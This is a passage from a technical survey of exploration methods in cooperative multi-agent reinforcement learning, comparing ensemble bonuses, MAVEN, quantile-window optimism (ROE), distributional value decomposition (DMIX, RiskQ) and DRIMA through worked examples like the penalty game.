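Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace counts with an ensemble. In their framework, EMAX, each agent has K value networks with different initial weights, trained on different samples of the team's experience. During training the agent picks the action with the highest value of

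mean of the K estimates + β × standard deviation of the K estimates

where β sets the strength of the bonus. Such disagreement usually stands in for epistemic uncertainty, but Schäfer and colleagues want it to do something more. When an action succeeds only if teammates join in, its rewards vary with what they do, so the networks go on disagreeing about it. The bonus should therefore lead agents to actions that need cooperation, while disagreement about simple movement soon disappears.

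The penalty game shows how long this can last. If each network's estimate were the average of n independent tries, the disagreement would be about 9.43/√n for a1 and 5.66/√n for a2. EMAX would then behave like the plain standard-deviation bonus with c = β/√n, and a1 would come first only while n is below 8β². Schäfer and colleagues tried values of β between 0.1 and 1, and even at β = 1, a1 would come first for fewer than eight tries. Real networks also disagree because of their initial weights, which may prolong the effect. In the coin version, a3 would come first at all of these values. Danino and Shimkin also explored by ensemble disagreement, and noise on a busy road misled their taxis in the same way.

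EMAX also computes the learning target from the average of the K estimates for the next step instead of from an older copy of the network, which reduces noise. After training, the agent chooses its action by a majority vote among the networks' preferred actions.

Schäfer and colleagues added EMAX with K = 5 to independent DQN, VDN and QMIX and tested them on 21 tasks (8 in foraging, 4 in boulder pushing, 6 in a robot warehouse and 3 in small particle worlds), with five runs each. EMAX raised final returns by 60% for independent DQN (higher on 18 tasks), 47% for VDN (16 tasks) and 538% for QMIX (20 tasks). The QMIX gain is so large partly because ordinary QMIX got no reward on several tasks. They also compared against the exploration methods MAVEN, EMC and CDS and the policy-gradient methods IPPO and MAPPO. Independent DQN with EMAX beat all of these in the four larger warehouse tasks, while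 MAPPO was best in the two smaller ones.

The boulder task resembles the penalty game. All agents must push in the same direction at once to earn 0.1 each, and a push by only some of them brings a penalty of 0.01. Suppose an agent's partners move at random in four directions. With two agents beside the boulder, pushing still has the better average. With four agents, if each one receives these amounts, pushing averages −0.0083 and not pushing −0.0058, so relative overgeneralisation occurs. No baseline earned a positive reward in the four-agent task, but VDN and QMIX with EMAX solved it. EMAX therefore overcame miscoordination in this task, although the penalty is small compared with the reward.

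In a foraging task, agents with EMAX stayed closer to food and chose to pick it up more often when that required cooperation. Ablations suggest that exploration accounts for only part of EMAX's benefit. Replacing the UCB rule with ε-greedy exploration lowered returns clearly in a foraging task but only slightly in a particle task with frequent rewards. Replacing the averaged targets lowered returns for all the algorithms. Using K = 5 roughly doubles training time (from 16.8 to 33.0 seconds per 10,000 steps for independent DQN), and K = 8 gave no further gain.

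### MAVEN: one random draw for the whole team

Agents can also coordinate their exploration by sharing a random variable. In MAVEN, by Mahajan and colleagues, the team draws a latent variable z at the start of each episode, and all agents condition their values on it throughout. A separate policy learns from the total return which z to draw. Training also maximises the mutual information between z and the team's behaviour, so that different values of z lead to recognisably different behaviour.

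If one value of z made both agents play a1 in the penalty game, a single draw would switch them to that action together. The return for that z would always be 8, while the return for a z that made both play a3 would average 0 in the coin version. The policy over z could therefore distinguish the two by their average returns. However, such a z is not guaranteed to emerge, because the objective rewards variety rather than any particular joint action.

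In a ten-step game with a best possible total of 13, QMIX stopped at 10 and MAVEN reached 13 (medians over 20 runs). On SMAC, MAVEN beat QMIX on the two hardest maps tested and was about equal on easier ones. When Mahajan and colleagues closed the shorter of two corridors on another StarCraft map after five million steps, MAVEN switched to the longer one, but QMIX did not recover. In the sparse-reward results in the table above, MAVEN did far worse than ordinary QMIX on all six tasks. MAVEN and DLTV appear again as baselines for risk-based exploration on SMAC.

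### Dividing exploration among the agents

Giving every agent the same bonus ignores differences in what each can usefully explore. Two 2026 papers from Seoul National University adjust the bonus for each agent. They use a novelty reward based on successor distance, which measures how long it takes to get from one state to another. An agent gets a larger reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited in the episode.

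Oh, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give agent i the reward

team reward + β × hᵢ × novelty rewardᵢ

The common factor β falls as the team's return rises. The weight hᵢ depends on how steady the agent's novelty reward is. If that reward has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its quality is μ²/(μ² + σ²). The weight hᵢ is then 1 + λ(quality − 0.5), kept between 0.1 and 2 in most tasks. With λ = 3, an agent whose novelty reward has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 has a quality of 0.8 and a weight of 1.9. An agent with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 has a quality of 0.2 and a weight of 0.1, so it explores far less.

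The method was tested on seven tasks with ten runs each. In one, eight agents must pass through a narrow corridor from opposite sides. The method averaged +190, against −259 for a fixed bonus, −1,477 for MAPPO with no bonus and −1,584 for MAVEN. The difference from the fixed bonus is not statistically significant because the fixed-bonus runs varied so much. In a battle with 27 marines, a fixed bonus did equally well (0.449 against 0.447). The method's performance also depends on the novelty measure. When visit counts, policy entropy or the prediction error of a random network replaced the original measure, the corridor average fell to between −1,097 and −1,626, because these measures gave all agents about the same quality.

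Oh, Yoon and Kim take nearly the opposite approach to EMAX. They treat variation that teammates cause as noise and reduce exploration by the agents that experience it, whereas Schäfer and colleagues treat it as a sign that cooperation may be beneficial. The first method measures novelty per agent and the second measures estimated value per action, so both can be right on their own tasks. But in a game like the penalty game, the agents that most need to explore together are those whose results depend on each other.

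*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) sets the amount of exploration through a constraint. Its method, EFXplorer, maximises novelty while keeping the team's return at least as high as that of a reference policy, such as the previous one. Each agent has an exploration budget z, a target for its total novelty reward. At each step, the smaller of two quantities determines the update: how much better the joint action is than the reference policy's average, and how far the expected novelty exceeds the remaining budget. Novelty therefore affects the update only when the task is going well enough. The budgets then move towards the novelty achieved in the most exploratory episode whose return exceeded a running reference.

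EFXplorer did better than MAPPO, IPPO and several exploration methods on three sets of tasks, with five runs each. Fixing the budget at zero suppressed exploration, and fixing it at the maximum broke coordination. A plain weighted sum of task reward and novelty was also sensitive to the weight. On the corridor task, 0.1 worked, but 0.02 and 1 did not.

The constraint preserves the team's existing coordination, even when that is a bad equilibrium. If both agents in the penalty game have settled on a2 and one tries a1, the joint action is about 12 worse than the reference. That number is the smaller of the two, so the update moves the agent away from a1 however novel it is. Chance can also distort the budgets, because a lucky episode beats the running reference as easily as a good one.

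## Acting on the upper part of the return distribution

DLTV and EMAX add a bonus for uncertainty to an action's average return. An agent that has learned a quantile function for each action can be optimistic without a separate bonus, by ranking actions on their better returns alone:

score of a = average of a's quantile function over the levels from α to 1

An agent can rank actions by the average of their return quantiles at levels from α to 1, a range called the quantile window. This average is the ordinary action value at α = 0 and the mean of the best quarter of returns at α = 0.75. An agent with α above 0 is risk-seeking, while a risk-averse agent averages over a low window, such as levels 0 to 0.25. Dabney and colleagues showed that changing the levels from which IQN samples amounts to ranking actions by a distortion risk measure, an average that gives some quantile levels more weight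 than others.

### The window in the two games

In the penalty game, an agent that compares averages prefers a1 only if its teammate plays a1 with probability p above 3/8. A window that starts above 3/8 lowers this threshold. The window for a2 then contains only 0s, unless p is large enough to favour a1 anyway, so a1 ranks first if its own window has a positive average. The 8s fill a share p of a1's distribution, at the top, which gives the condition

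8p − 12(1 − α − p) > 0, or p > 0.6 (1 − α)

When each action is valued by the mean of its best 25% of returns, a1 ranks first if the teammate plays a1 more than 15% of the time. With the best 1% of returns, this threshold falls to 0.6%. If the teammate plays all three actions equally often, a1 ranks first for any α above 4/9, where α is the fraction of lowest returns left out of the mean. A teammate that ranks a2 first and explores with ε = 0.05 plays a1 once in 60 rounds on average, so a1 ranks first only if α is above 0.972.

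The table gives the scores against the random teammate in the coin version. In the original game a3 has the same score as a2.

| α | a1 | a2 | a3 with the coin | Ranked first, original game | Ranked first, coin version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.33 | −4.00 | −4.00 | a2 and a3 | a2 and a3 |
| 0.4 | −0.89 | 0.00 | 1.33 | a2 and a3 | a3 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 4.00 | a1 | a3 |
| 0.65 | 7.05 | 0.00 | 5.71 | a1 | a1 |
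| 0.7 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 6.67 | a1 | a1 |
| 0.75 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 8.00 | a1 | a1 and a3 |
| 0.99 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 12.00 | a1 | a3 |

In the coin version, a1 comes first only for α between 0.61 and 0.75. Above 0.75, the window is so narrow that lucky flips fill more than half of it for a3. This range is easier to hit than the one for skewed updates because a1's lead reaches 2 points at α = 2/3, whereas with skewed updates it never exceeded about 0.02 points. But the range depends on the teammate's behaviour. If the teammate ranks a2 first and explores with ε = 0.5, a1 comes first for α between 0.81 and 0.875, so no single α works with both teammates.

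Larger teams need a narrower window of top returns. In the many-agent version of the penalty game, an agent in a team of five that plays a1 with random teammates gets the 8 once in 81 tries on average, which is enough to fill the top 1% of its returns. In a team of six, it gets the 8 only once in 243 tries, so the top 1% averages −3.8 and a2 ranks first.

### Return distributions in value decomposition: DFAC and DMIX

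So far each agent has learned from its own returns. With value decomposition, the team also has to combine the agents' return distributions, which is harder than combining single values. *DFAC Framework* proves that if QMIX's mixing network takes the agents' random returns as input in place of their values, the agents' individual best actions can differ from the team's best joint action.

Suppose the mixing function cubes an agent's return, which is a monotonic operation. The agent picks a certain return of 2 over an even chance of 0 or 3, which averages 1.5. But the gamble is better for the team, because after cubing it averages 13.5, while the certain return becomes 8.

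DFAC avoids this by splitting each distribution into its mean and its shape, which is whatever remains after subtracting the mean. The mixing network handles only the means. DMIX, the version built on QMIX, is

Z_tot = M(Q₁, …, Qₙ | s) + Σ (Zᵢ − Qᵢ)

where Zᵢ is agent i's return distribution, Qᵢ its mean, M the monotonic mixing network and s the state. The shapes average to zero, so the mean of Z_tot is exactly what QMIX would compute, and the agents' choices match the team's as long as everyone ranks actions by their means. DDN is the version built on VDN, with a plain sum in place of M. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a version built on QPLEX.

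Finding the exact distribution of a sum takes a lot of computation, so DFAC uses a quantile mixture, which adds the agents' quantile functions level by level. If two agents each have an even chance of −6 or +6, the mixture gives −12 below level 0.5 and +12 above it, as if both agents always got the same outcome. If their outcomes were independent, they would sum to 0 half the time. The effect appears in a version of the two-step game with random rewards, where DMIX learned a mean of 8.14 and a variance of 25.3 for a joint action whose reward had mean 8 and variance 29. The agents' own distributions had variances of 6.81 and 5.87, which would add up to only 12.7 if they were independent. In the mixture the standard deviations add up instead, giving a variance of (2.61 + 2.42)² = 25.3.

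On each of the five hardest SMAC maps, DMIX had a higher final median win rate than QMIX, and DDN did better still. These agents chose actions by their mean returns, so the gains come from learning return distributions and don't show that optimism helps.

The monotonic network cannot fit all nine payoffs of the original penalty game, and this affects what a quantile window can do. Each joint action has a deterministic payoff, so an exact fit would show no spread for any action, and a window from 0.99 to 1 would rank the actions just as the mean does. But when a single mean has to represent both a payoff of 8 and several of −12, quantile regression can lower its loss by spreading out the distribution for a1, and the window probably picks up that spread. The spread of an agent's distribution in DMIX thus mixes randomness in the returns with poor fit, and the network does not separate the two.

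### ROE, line by line

Oh and colleagues turned the quantile window into an exploration method, Risk-based Optimistic Exploration (ROE), that works with any algorithm that learns return distributions. The agents start with a very narrow window at the top and widen it during training. Their algorithm works as follows:

- **Lines 1 to 4** set the schedule. The designer chooses its length k, a starting risk level and a final one, on a scale where 1 means only the highest level, 0.5 the upper half, 0 the full range, −0.5 the lower half and −1 only the lowest level. The difference divided by k is the change per step.
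- **Line 5** fills the replay buffer with random experience. On SMAC this phase lasts 50,000 steps, and agents act either at random or ε-greedily. Its purpose is to make the learned quantile functions rise with the level, as they should, before anyone acts on them.
- **Lines 6 to 10** start the main loop. Each agent takes the action with the highest average over the current window [α, β], and the team stores the result. There is no ε in this choice.
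- **Lines 11 and 12** train the networks by quantile regression on a batch from the buffer. Both the levels to be estimated and the levels of the next step's returns come from the current window.
- **Lines 13 to 18** lower the risk level by a fixed amount until step k and then hold it.

For DMIX, the window starts at levels 0.99 to 1, and α falls linearly to 0. ROE-N, the risk-neutral variant, stops there. ROE-A, the risk-averse variant, then lowers β from 1 to 0.25, so the agents end up ranking actions by their worst quarter of returns.

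The optimistic phase can be very short. In the reported runs of DMIX on SMAC, it lasts 10,000 or 50,000 of 8 million steps, at most about 0.6% of training and no longer than the random phase before it. For ROE-N, any lasting benefit must come from the data the agents collect during those steps and the direction in which those steps push the networks. The predator-prey schedules are much longer, at 100,000 or 500,000 of 800,000 steps.

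In the coin version, this schedule passes through the useful range of α, staying between 0.75 and 0.61 for about 7,000 steps when k = 50,000. But for the first 24% of the schedule, the window favours the coin. If both agents settle on a3 during that time, a3 returns 12 half the time and −12 otherwise, so its score becomes 12 for any α above 0.5 and 12α/(1 − α) below that. Their old estimates for a1 come from random play and are lower than this at every α. So a1 does not rank first when α reaches 0.75 or at any later point, and the team ends with an average return of 0.

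### Training on the window as well

Line 12 makes ROE more optimistic than its action rule alone would. In an episode of ten undiscounted steps, each with a reward of +1 or −1 decided by a fair coin flip, the total return averages 0 and the best quarter of totals averages 3.9. If an agent trains only on the window from 0.75 to 1, its estimate for the last step is +1, because the best quarter of returns there is always +1. The step before it then has targets of 1 + 1 or 1 − 1, the best quarter of which is always 2. The estimate grows by 1 with each earlier step and reaches 10 at the first step, although a total of 10 requires ten lucky flips in a row and has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The agent would therefore choose this gamble over a guaranteed return of 8. If it had learned the full distribution and used the window only to choose actions, it would value the gamble at 3.9 and take the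 8.

Few methods distort the learned values. According to Özalp (2026), conventional distributional methods for risk-averse learning apply pessimism only when updating the policy, not when training the value network (the critic). Özalp's *Stochastic Actor-Critic* applies it to both, but it models only the randomness of the next step and uses the mean for everything after that. In the coin-flip episode, this one-step distribution would be ±1 at every step, so the window would add 1 to the estimate rather than 10.

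Training on the window may also have an advantage in DMIX. If ROE's implementation computes each agent's mean as IQN does, but with quantile levels from the window, the mixing network receives window averages instead of true means. The agents' individual choices then form the joint action with the highest estimated window average, for the same reason that they form the one with the highest estimated mean in ordinary DMIX. Oh and colleagues do not make this argument.

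### Dynamic risk distortion

Lyu and Amato proposed a similar schedule three years earlier for agents that learn independently. In their method, dynamic risk distortion, the network is meant to learn the return distribution without optimism, while the agent considers mainly the higher quantile levels when it chooses an action. But their summary of IQN also uses distorted levels in the loss, and training that way would bring back the inflation in the coin-flip episode.

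They tested two distortions, each with a strength η that falls during training. CVnaR (conditional value-not-at-risk) is the quantile window from η to 1. The printed formula, 1 − ητ with τ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, actually gives levels from 1 − η to 1, so it becomes more optimistic as η falls. The formula 1 − (1 − η)τ would do what the text describes. The other distortion, Wang, keeps all levels but shifts weight towards the higher ones:

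Wang(η, τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With η = 1 it turns the level 0.5 into 0.84 and the level 0.1 into 0.39. Lyu and Amato write that Wang almost always returns 1 as η approaches 1, but at η = 1 it returns a level above 0.99 only 9% of the time.

Against a random teammate, Wang ranks a1 first in the original penalty game if η is above about 0.36, but it never does so in the coin version. Wang gives some weight to every quantile level, so the lucky flips count at every η, and a3 stays ahead of a1 by at least 1.3 points. The quantile window has a usable range in the coin version because its lower edge is sharp.

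In the experiments, η was equal to ε, so optimism and random exploration faded together. For CVnaR in the penalty game, this works early on. If the teammate ranks a2 first, the agent still ranks a1 first as long as ε is above 0.64. Lyu and Amato found a separate schedule that lowers η from 0.9 to 0.4 more appropriate, though the difference was small. A final η of 0.4 keeps some optimism. At that value, an agent that knew both payoffs would be indifferent between a certain 8 and the coin.

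They tested the distortions on a 4×4 grid where agents earn a reward of 1 for reaching a target at the same time. Moves went astray with probability 0.3, compared with 0.1 in their other experiments. Over 20 random seeds, adding either distortion to their method for scaling learning rates by likelihood led agents to the best policy sooner. A fixed distortion also improved plain IQN enough to beat a deep lenient learner, but they warn that without annealing the policy remains exposed to chance. The task is only a mild test of that exposure because, although a stray move can prevent or cause a meeting, success always earns 1 and no action offers a larger reward for a lucky outcome, as the coin does.

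### Does an equal risk level produce matching actions?

Oh and colleagues argue that ROE helps agents cooperate because agents with the same risk level will take similarly optimistic actions. They support this with a one-step game, played with DMIX, in which the best payoff is 8. ε-greedy agents ended at 5, agents with DLTV's bonus reached 8 half the time and 5 otherwise, and agents with a fixed window from 0.75 to 1 reached 8 more often than either.

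The claim holds when the window contains only each action's best return, a single joint action has the highest payoff, and the environment is deterministic. Each agent then picks its own part of that joint action, as in distributed Q-learning. With a wider window, agents with equal risk levels can choose actions that clash. This happens in the Climb Game when each agent has learned against a random teammate and α is between 1/3 and 4/9. Agent 1 ranks B first because B's two highest payoffs are 7 and 6, while A's are 11 and 0. Agent 2 ranks A first because the two highest payoffs of its best alternative, C, are 6 and 5. They play (B, A) and get −30. A linear schedule that lowers α from 0.99 to 0 is in this range for about 11% of its length.

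Equal risk levels also do not break ties between equally good joint actions, and ROE has no rule like the one distributed Q-learning uses to keep the current choice.

*RiskQ* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) states the requirement formally for value decomposition. Under its Risk-sensitive Individual-Global-Max (RIGM) principle, the joint action with the best risk-adjusted return must consist of each agent's own risk-adjusted best action. The paper proves that methods such as DFAC, which guarantee this for the mean return, do not guarantee it for a quantile. It proves a similar result for DRIMA, a method with separate risk levels for teammates and for chance.

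DMIX shows how the match fails. Suppose the mixing network multiplies agent 1's mean by 3 and leaves the shape alone, as DMIX's formula does. Agent 1 has an action with mean 0 and a window average of 5, and another with mean 3 and a window average of 4. It chooses the action with 5. For the team, that action is worth 3 × 0 + 5 = 5, and the other is worth 3 × 3 + 1 = 10. (This assumes that the network mixes true means. If it mixes window averages, the mismatch disappears.)

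DDN does not have this problem. Its joint quantile function is the sum of the agents' quantile functions, so the joint window average is the sum of the agents' window averages, and each agent's best choice is also the team's. Shen and colleagues' RiskQ generalises this to a weighted sum, with weights from an attention network, and satisfies RIGM for quantiles and for distortion risk measures. If the weights depend only on the state, the joint mean is restricted to a sum of per-agent terms, as in VDN, and cannot reproduce the payoffs of the penalty game.

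A team that satisfies RIGM can still choose a joint action because of its lucky returns, since the principle only requires the agents to agree on the joint action that is best under the risk measure. In the coin version, the best quarter of returns averages 12 for (a3, a3) and 8 for (a1, a1). A risk-seeking team that satisfies RIGM will therefore coordinate without error on the coin, (a3, a3), as long as α stays above 0.4.

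### The convergence bound

Oh and colleagues support the schedule with a proof. They define the distance between two sets of quantile functions as the largest gap between them at any level, for any state and action. Restricting distributions to a window never increases this distance, because it only drops some of the levels. If the learning update is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the distance between any two estimates by the discount factor γ, the update with a window is a contraction too. Repeating it with a fixed window converges to a single fixed point, the return distribution for that risk level.

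As the window moves, so does the fixed point, and the estimates lag behind. Their Proposition 1 limits the lag to

Σ from i = 1 to t − 1 of γᵗ⁻ⁱ × (distance between fixed points i and i + 1) + γᵗ × (distance at the start)

With γ = 0.99, the sum is at most 99 times the largest distance the fixed point moves in one update. A slow schedule therefore keeps the estimates close to the current target.

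The condition that the update is a contraction holds when the agent evaluates a fixed policy. It can fail when the agent is learning to act well, because the agent then uses the action that currently looks best, and this choice can switch abruptly. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* proves that this update is not a contraction in any distance between distributions. In its example, state x₁ leads to state x₂, where one action gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1.1 or −0.9 with equal probability. The second action is better, with a mean of 0.1. Suppose all estimates are correct except that the agent estimates the second action's rewards as 0.9 or −1.1. The largest gap between estimated and correct returns is then 0.2. Since the estimated mean is −0.1, the agent chooses the certain 0 and copies it back to x₁, where the correct return is 1.1 or −0.9. The largest gap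 is now 1.1.

A window does not solve this problem, because two actions can have nearly equal averages inside the window but different shapes. If the gamble also returns −5 half the time, and its other two outcomes occur a quarter of the time each, the same example works for a window from 0.5 to 1. The fixed point to which Proposition 1 measures the distance may also not exist. If the two actions have exactly equal means, a rule that breaks the tie differently depending on the current estimate can make the distribution at x₁ alternate forever.

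A weaker but still useful guarantee remains. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* also proves that, from any starting point, the means converge to the optimal action values when the agent ranks actions by their means. Once ROE-N's window has widened to the full range, this result applies to a single agent that has exact value tables, sees the state and keeps trying every action. It does not cover ROE-A, which never returns to ranking by means. It also does not help with relative overgeneralisation, because the theory does not cover teammates, and the estimates can stay close to their fixed point while the agents play a2.

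### A fixed preference for risk biases exploration

Optimism has also drawn an objection in single-agent learning, where no teammate can justify it. *Pitfall of Optimism* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2023) argues that an agent that always favours uncertain actions collects biased data, which the paper calls a one-sided tendency on risk. The paper tests this on a row of five states, with the agent starting in the middle. The left end gives a reward of about 10, and the right end gives about 5 or about 13 with equal probability, an average of 9.

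An agent with DLTV's bonus went right so often that it never learned the value of the left end. After 20,000 steps it began trying other actions, but by then the bonus had decayed so far that the agent was mostly exploiting. Cho and colleagues conclude that letting optimism decay does not solve the problem. When they multiplied the bonus by a random number from a normal distribution, so that the agent was sometimes optimistic and sometimes pessimistic, it found the left end.

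The experiment tested a variance bonus, but a quantile window would also prefer the right end for every α above 0.2, which covers 80% of a linear schedule from 0.99 to 0. Two features of ROE make the damage less likely to last. First, a window average can never exceed the best return the agent has learned to expect, whereas DLTV's bonus, with a coefficient of 50, can be many times larger than any return. Second, ROE begins with random experience, from which the agent can learn that the left end yields 10. It would then switch to the left once α fell below 0.2, provided the network had not forgotten. This second safeguard fails in the coin version of the penalty game, because random play with a random teammate makes a1 look bad on average.

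As a remedy, Cho and colleagues propose perturbed quantile regression (PQR), which draws random weights for the quantile levels at every step and ranks actions by the weighted average. The random weights affect only the choice of action, while the learning targets use the unweighted distribution, as in dynamic risk distortion. The weights approach equality over time. Cho and colleagues prove that the means converge to the optimal values if the weights stay bounded and the largest difference they can make to any action's value, summed over all steps, is finite. A quantile window that widens to the full range after k steps and affects only action choice meets both conditions, so the theorem covers a version of ROE-N without line 12.

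On 55 Atari games, PQR's mean score after 50 million frames was 1,121% of a human player's, against 559% for QR-DQN and 902% for IQN. Its median was 124%, against 118% for QR-DQN and 131% for IQN. Much of PQR's advantage in the mean therefore comes from a few games with very high scores. Dabney and colleagues had found that, with fixed risk preferences, risk-seeking IQN did no better on Atari than the risk-neutral version, while risk-averse versions did better.

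Random risk preferences cause miscoordination in a team, a problem that single agents do not have. In the penalty game, a persistent preference for high returns leads both agents to a1 at the same time. If each agent instead drew its own weights, and those weights ranked a1 first a quarter of the time, both agents would play a1 in only one round out of 16 on average, and one would play it alone in six, with a penalty of 12 each time. Drawing one set of weights for the whole team, much as MAVEN's agents share a random variable, would avoid most of these mismatches.

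## Being optimistic about teammates but not about luck

A quantile window fails in the coin version because the distribution it cuts mixes the teammate's changing actions with the coin. To be optimistic only about its teammate, an agent has to tell the two apart. The slot-machine argument shows that it can't do this from its own actions and rewards while the teammate's behaviour stays fixed. Lyu and Amato try to separate them by how familiar a bad return looks. Two later methods, DRIMA and optimistic value functions, start from the value of each joint action.

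### Time difference likelihood

Lyu and Amato keep the idea of hysteretic Q-learning, a smaller learning rate for bad surprises, but let the rate vary from sample to sample. Their time difference likelihood (TDL) measures how well a new estimate of the return fits the distribution the agent has learned so far. The agent calculates it as follows:

1. For the action it took, it reads off the current estimates of the return at several random quantile levels (16 in the main experiments).
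2. It computes the targets, which are the reward plus the discounted return of the best next action, also at random levels.
3. It joins the current estimates with straight lines to get a cumulative distribution, and adds up the probability that this distribution gives to a small interval around each target.

When the targets are sorted, the intervals touch, so the total is roughly the share of the current distribution between the lowest and highest targets. If the current estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the likelihood is 0.4 for targets that run from 2 to 6 and 0 for targets that run from −5 to −1.

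The agent learns at the full rate when a target is above the estimate. When the target is below, the agent multiplies the rate by β or the likelihood, whichever is larger. The floor β is necessary because an untrained network's estimates may bunch together or come out in reverse order, which makes the likelihood extreme, such as 0 or 1. With a rate of 0, the agent would not learn from bad outcomes at all. Values of β between 0.2 and 0.4 worked well.

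Early in training, the current estimates differ from the targets, so the likelihood is low and the agent stays optimistic. As the two get closer, the likelihood rises and the agent becomes more neutral. This resembles the falling temperature in lenient learning, but without a temperature table or schedule.

The likelihood cannot help in the penalty game, however. On the last step of an episode the target is a single number, the reward, so the range between the lowest and highest target has no width. The likelihood is then 0 and the rate for bad surprises falls to β. With quantile regression, slowing the downward steps by a factor β makes the estimate for level τ settle at level τ / (τ + β(1 − τ)). At β = 0.4, the estimate that should be the median settles at level 0.71. Against a random teammate, the averages of these shifted quantiles are −0.89 for a1, −2 for a2 and 0.57 for a3 with the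 coin. The agent therefore finds a1 in the original game but prefers a3 in the coin version, and no other β puts a1 first in the coin version.

The likelihood has more information to use in longer tasks, but it measures how familiar an outcome is, not what caused it. Rare accidents stay unfamiliar even after a teammate's steady rate of exploration has become familiar. Lyu and Amato write that the likelihood stays small for whatever remains unpredictable, whether because of chance or changes in teammates' policies. If so, the agent also remains optimistic about some chance outcomes.

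### Meeting in a grid

Most of their experiments use the same 4×4 grid as their tests of dynamic risk distortion, but moves go astray with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3. The target moves, and the agents see its position and their own only intermittently. An episode ends when they reach the target together or after 40 steps. All results come from 20 random seeds.

With two agents, quantile learners with and without TDL both beat an older hysteretic network, which came near the best policy on only some seeds. The version without TDL produced fewer near-optimal joint policies over time. The ranking was the same on 5×5 and 6×6 grids, but the 3×3 grid was too easy to separate the methods.

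A second set of runs used noisy images as observations, which allowed a comparison with a lenient deep learner. With two agents the lenient learner solved the task but less reliably, whereas the TDL agents reached the best solution on every run. The gap widened with team size:

| Agents | Lenient deep learner | Hysteretic quantile learner with TDL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Solves the task, with high variance | Best solution on every run |
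| 4 | Fails half the time | Failure rate falls to 0 |
| 5 | Learns no effective policy | Learns, though noisily |

The lenient learner may have struggled partly because Lyu and Amato tuned its parameters one at a time. In a separate task, two agents carry a box that moves only if they push the same way. Both methods succeeded over 60 runs, and the TDL agents needed less experience.

Larger teams have more random slips as well as more exploration. At a slip rate of 0.1, all moves go as intended 81% of the time with two agents and 59% with five. At a slip rate of 0.3, the figure for two agents is 49%. Lyu and Amato explain that dynamic risk distortion helped in the runs at 0.3 because TDL is unreliable early in training, and the distortion keeps the agents optimistic until the estimates have settled.

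The most direct evidence that TDL can distinguish between causes comes from the four-agent task. During the period of fastest improvement, the likelihood was much higher on steps where the agent itself was exploring than on steps where only its teammates were. Lyu and Amato take this to mean that the method separates an agent's own mistakes from its teammates' exploration. A simpler explanation is that the agent learns a distribution for each of its own actions but does not condition on its teammates' actions. When the agent explores, the result is judged against the distribution for the exploratory action and need not be surprising. When a teammate explores, the agent's estimates do not reflect the change. To show that TDL separates teammates' exploration from luck, Lyu and Amato would need to compare steps on which a teammate explored with steps on which a move slipped, and they do not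 report this comparison.

### Averaging out luck before applying optimism

A central learner can separate teammates' choices from luck more simply, because it records the joint action. It can first average the returns of each joint action, then let each agent be optimistic about what its teammates might do. In the coin version, the average for (a3, a3) is 0, which gives the original penalty game. Any rule that solves the original game therefore also solves the coin version when applied to these averages.

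Too much optimism then no longer leads to the wrong choice in the coin version. With quantile windows on raw returns, a1 came first only for α between 0.61 and 0.75. With windows on the joint averages, it comes first for every α above 4/9. Even an agent that rates each action by its best joint average gets the right values, 8 for a1 and 0 for a3. The same rule applied to raw returns is distributed Q-learning, which permanently values the coin at 12.

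A drawback of this approach is that it needs enough data to estimate the averages reliably. After a single flip of the coin, the average for (a3, a3) is 12 half the time, and after ten flips it still exceeds 8 with a probability of 1.1%. Larger teams have far more joint actions than they can try, so a network has to estimate the averages for most of them from the ones the team has tried.

The joint value must also depend on the agents' information, not on the true state. In the tiger problem, the state determines the reward for opening a door, so a learner that sees the state doesn't average over where the tiger might be. If the agents are then optimistic over everything that still varies, including the tiger's position, they may value opening a door at up to 20, when its average value given their information is −15.

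### DRIMA: one risk level for teammates, another for the environment

*Disentangling Sources of Risk for Distributional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Son, Kim et al., 2022) builds a deep learning method, DRIMA, on this distinction. Because teammates can adapt to each other and the environment cannot, DRIMA lets an agent be optimistic about its teammates and closer to neutral about the environment.

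In *DRIMA*, the slides for the paper, Son, Kim and colleagues describe a method that trains two estimators. One learns the return distribution of the joint action and takes a risk level for the environment, w_env. The other combines the agents' individual functions, takes a risk level for the agents, w_agt, and uses the joint estimator as its guide. Oh and colleagues note that the overall structure comes from QTRAN, which lets the joint estimator take any form. QTRAN requires the combined individual values to equal the joint value at the joint action the agents prefer, and to be at least the joint value for every other joint action.

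The table shows what the two levels would do in the coin version if both estimators were exact and the teammate played at random. "Best quarter" means the average over quantile levels from 0.75 to 1.

| Level for the environment | Level for the agents | Value of (a3, a3) | a1 | a2 | a3 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0 | −5.33 | −4 | −4 | a2 and a3 |
| Neutral | Best quarter | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | a1 |
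| Best quarter | Neutral | 12 | −5.33 | −4 | 0 | a3 |
| Best quarter | Best quarter | 12 | 8 | 0 | 12 | a3 |

Only the combination that Son and colleagues recommend finds a1. A method with a single risk level can use only the settings in the first row, the last row, or somewhere in between.

The trained networks may not match this ideal. The agents' choices can differ from the team's best joint action because the second estimator can rank a suboptimal action first. This mismatch does not depend on optimism, since it occurs under the neutral setting in the counterexample Shen and colleagues use to prove that DRIMA does not guarantee RIGM.

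Son and colleagues tested DRIMA on SMAC in four kinds of scenario: heavy exploration during training, rewards that could lead agents to locally good but inferior policies, teammates replaced at test time by agents that acted randomly or against the team, and ordinary battles. They report large gains for DRIMA under heavy exploration and misleading rewards, robust results with faulty teammates, and generally the best results in ordinary battles. The scenarios change the agents' behaviour or the reward, but none adds randomness to the environment. They therefore test the agents' risk level much more than the environment's, and an optimistic method that did not separate the two might have done as well.

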